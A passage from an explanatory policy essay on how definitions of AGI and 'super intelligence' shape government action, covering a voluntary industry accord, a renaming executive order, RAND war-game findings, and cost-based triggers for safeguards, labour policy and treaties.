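Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could hire different evaluators, apply different thresholds and both report success. The signatories are supposed to meet regularly to develop standards. Arnold & Porter thinks these standards could gain legal force indirectly, for example if customers write them into contracts or courts treat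 them as evidence of reasonable care.

An executive order that Trump signed the same day directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which adopts the existing legal meaning of AI. That meaning covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, and would probably include an email spam filter. "Super intelligence" is the strongest term in the debate about thresholds, but in official American documents it now doesn't mark any threshold.

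Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changes the government's terminology without changing which technologies federal law covers. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition for Congress to consider. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, laws that now apply to AI would no longer cover some products, while a broader one would bring others in.

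The term "super intelligence" may spread further without gaining a new meaning. In late November, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that the agency gave no details and that a binding rule could be challenged on free speech grounds. Investors could not learn from the term what a company's software can do.

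### War games about the day after AGI

Definitions can shape decisions even when no rule mentions them. RAND has explored this in its Day After AGI exercises, which simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the most senior security officials agree on advice for the president. Each exercise presents a national or economic security crisis that also shows how far AI has advanced, and participants must recommend what the government should do. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of such simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

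Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that the recommendations of participants in the scenario depended on how much time they thought was left to act, which depended in turn on what each of them meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

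Suppose two officials read the same intelligence report about a foreign laboratory. One thinks of AGI as software that can do most office work, expects it within a year, and wants emergency powers. The other thinks of it as a system that can also run factories, expects it in ten years, and wants to form a committee. They might argue about whether to act without noticing that they mean different things by AGI.

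Participants brought their own definitions, so we can't tell from the exercise whether the definitions caused the advice. Somebody who already favoured a race might prefer a definition that would be met soon. RAND could test this by giving half of the groups one written definition and half another. If advice differed as much among groups with the same definition as between groups with different ones, definitions would matter less than temperament or politics.

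Other scenarios produced advice that barely depended on the meaning of AGI. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. For a biological scenario, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, list proposals such as better disease surveillance and early warning, and tracking the spread of dangerous AI. A government could want all these measures even if its officials disagreed completely about AGI. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the report on the biological scenario, says the exercises are meant for preparedness rather than prediction.

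At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), two members of Congress and experts from research institutes and industry broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could seriously threaten security and the economy, even though the meaning of AGI was contested. They also broadly agreed that the risks didn't depend on a single milestone. People seem to need a definition of AGI mainly when they have to decide how fast to act, and that is when they have the least time to agree on one.

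### Acting too early and too late

How sure should officials be before they act? Let $E$ be the cost of acting when there was no need, $L$ the cost of failing to act when there was, and $p$ the probability that the danger is real. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{E}{E+L}$$

If acting too late is 50 times as harmful as acting too early, it makes sense to act when the probability that the threshold has been reached is about 2%. If it is three times as harmful, the probability should be 25%, and if the harms are equal, 50%. The same evidence can therefore justify safeguards on a model but be much too weak to justify ending a commercial licence.

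#### Safeguards

A late safeguard may be useless, because nobody can recall a released pathogen or a stolen model. That is a reason to set triggers early. But officials who act at a 2% probability will raise a false alarm about 49 times in 50, and companies will soon stop taking them seriously if each one is expensive, so the first response has to be cheap.

A policy can use a computing threshold to decide which models to test, then a dangerous-capability threshold to decide which to protect. Suppose 40 models pass the computing threshold and three of them are dangerous. Testing a model costs $1 million and protecting one properly costs $20 million. Protecting all 40 would cost $800 million, while testing all 40 and protecting the three would cost $100 million. This approach depends on reliable tests. If they missed one of the three dangerous models, the resulting harm might outweigh the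 $700 million saved.

Someone also has to check the markers often enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. Suppose a marker is normally reached a year before the danger it warns of. Officials who check once a year will notice it six months late on average, and could lose the whole year of warning. With monthly checks, the average delay is about two weeks.

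#### Jobs

In labour policy, the harm from acting too late is closer to the harm from acting too early. A government that waits too long leaves people without work or income, while one that moves too early may pay to retrain accountants as programmers just before AI takes over most programming. Labour policy can therefore rely on late markers, such as displaced workers and changes in productivity. Waiting for such markers would be disastrous for safeguards against a pathogen, but in labour policy they show which workers need help, which forecasters have often got wrong.

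The delay is easier to accept if the government builds the system in advance. A law could set up wage insurance now, with payments starting when unemployment in an occupation rose by a stated amount. Nobody would have to announce that AI had reached human level. Officials could use comparisons of AI's abilities with the demands of each job, like the OECD's, to decide where to look first. If the jobs never disappeared, the scheme would cost little.

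Some policies need no trigger. Sarma and colleagues say investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines. They also argue that governments should plan for unlikely but severe AI scenarios, just as they plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

#### International agreements

An agreement between rival governments needs a marker that each can check without trusting the other. AGI would be a terrible marker because there is no test for it that both sides accept, so inspectors couldn't disprove a government's claim that it hadn't built AGI. A government would have a strong motive to make that claim falsely if it believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. The RAND participants who saw such an advantage wanted to move faster, so a treaty that used AGI as its marker might even encourage the race it was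 meant to prevent.

Thresholds for dangerous abilities suit the purpose better, but to prove that a model could attack a power grid, one government might have to show the other how. Checking computing power would reveal less, since inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without seeing what a model has learned. Verification would still be difficult, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. A fixed limit would also gradually become less useful as algorithms improved.

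Countries also face different risks from a badly timed limit. The country leading in AI gives up more if the limit comes too early, while a country with weak cyber defences suffers more if it comes too late. They could therefore agree about AI's progress and still want different triggers. Agreeing to report serious incidents, such as a model breaking into outside computers, would be an easier first step, because governments would have to define an incident but not agree on how intelligent the model was.
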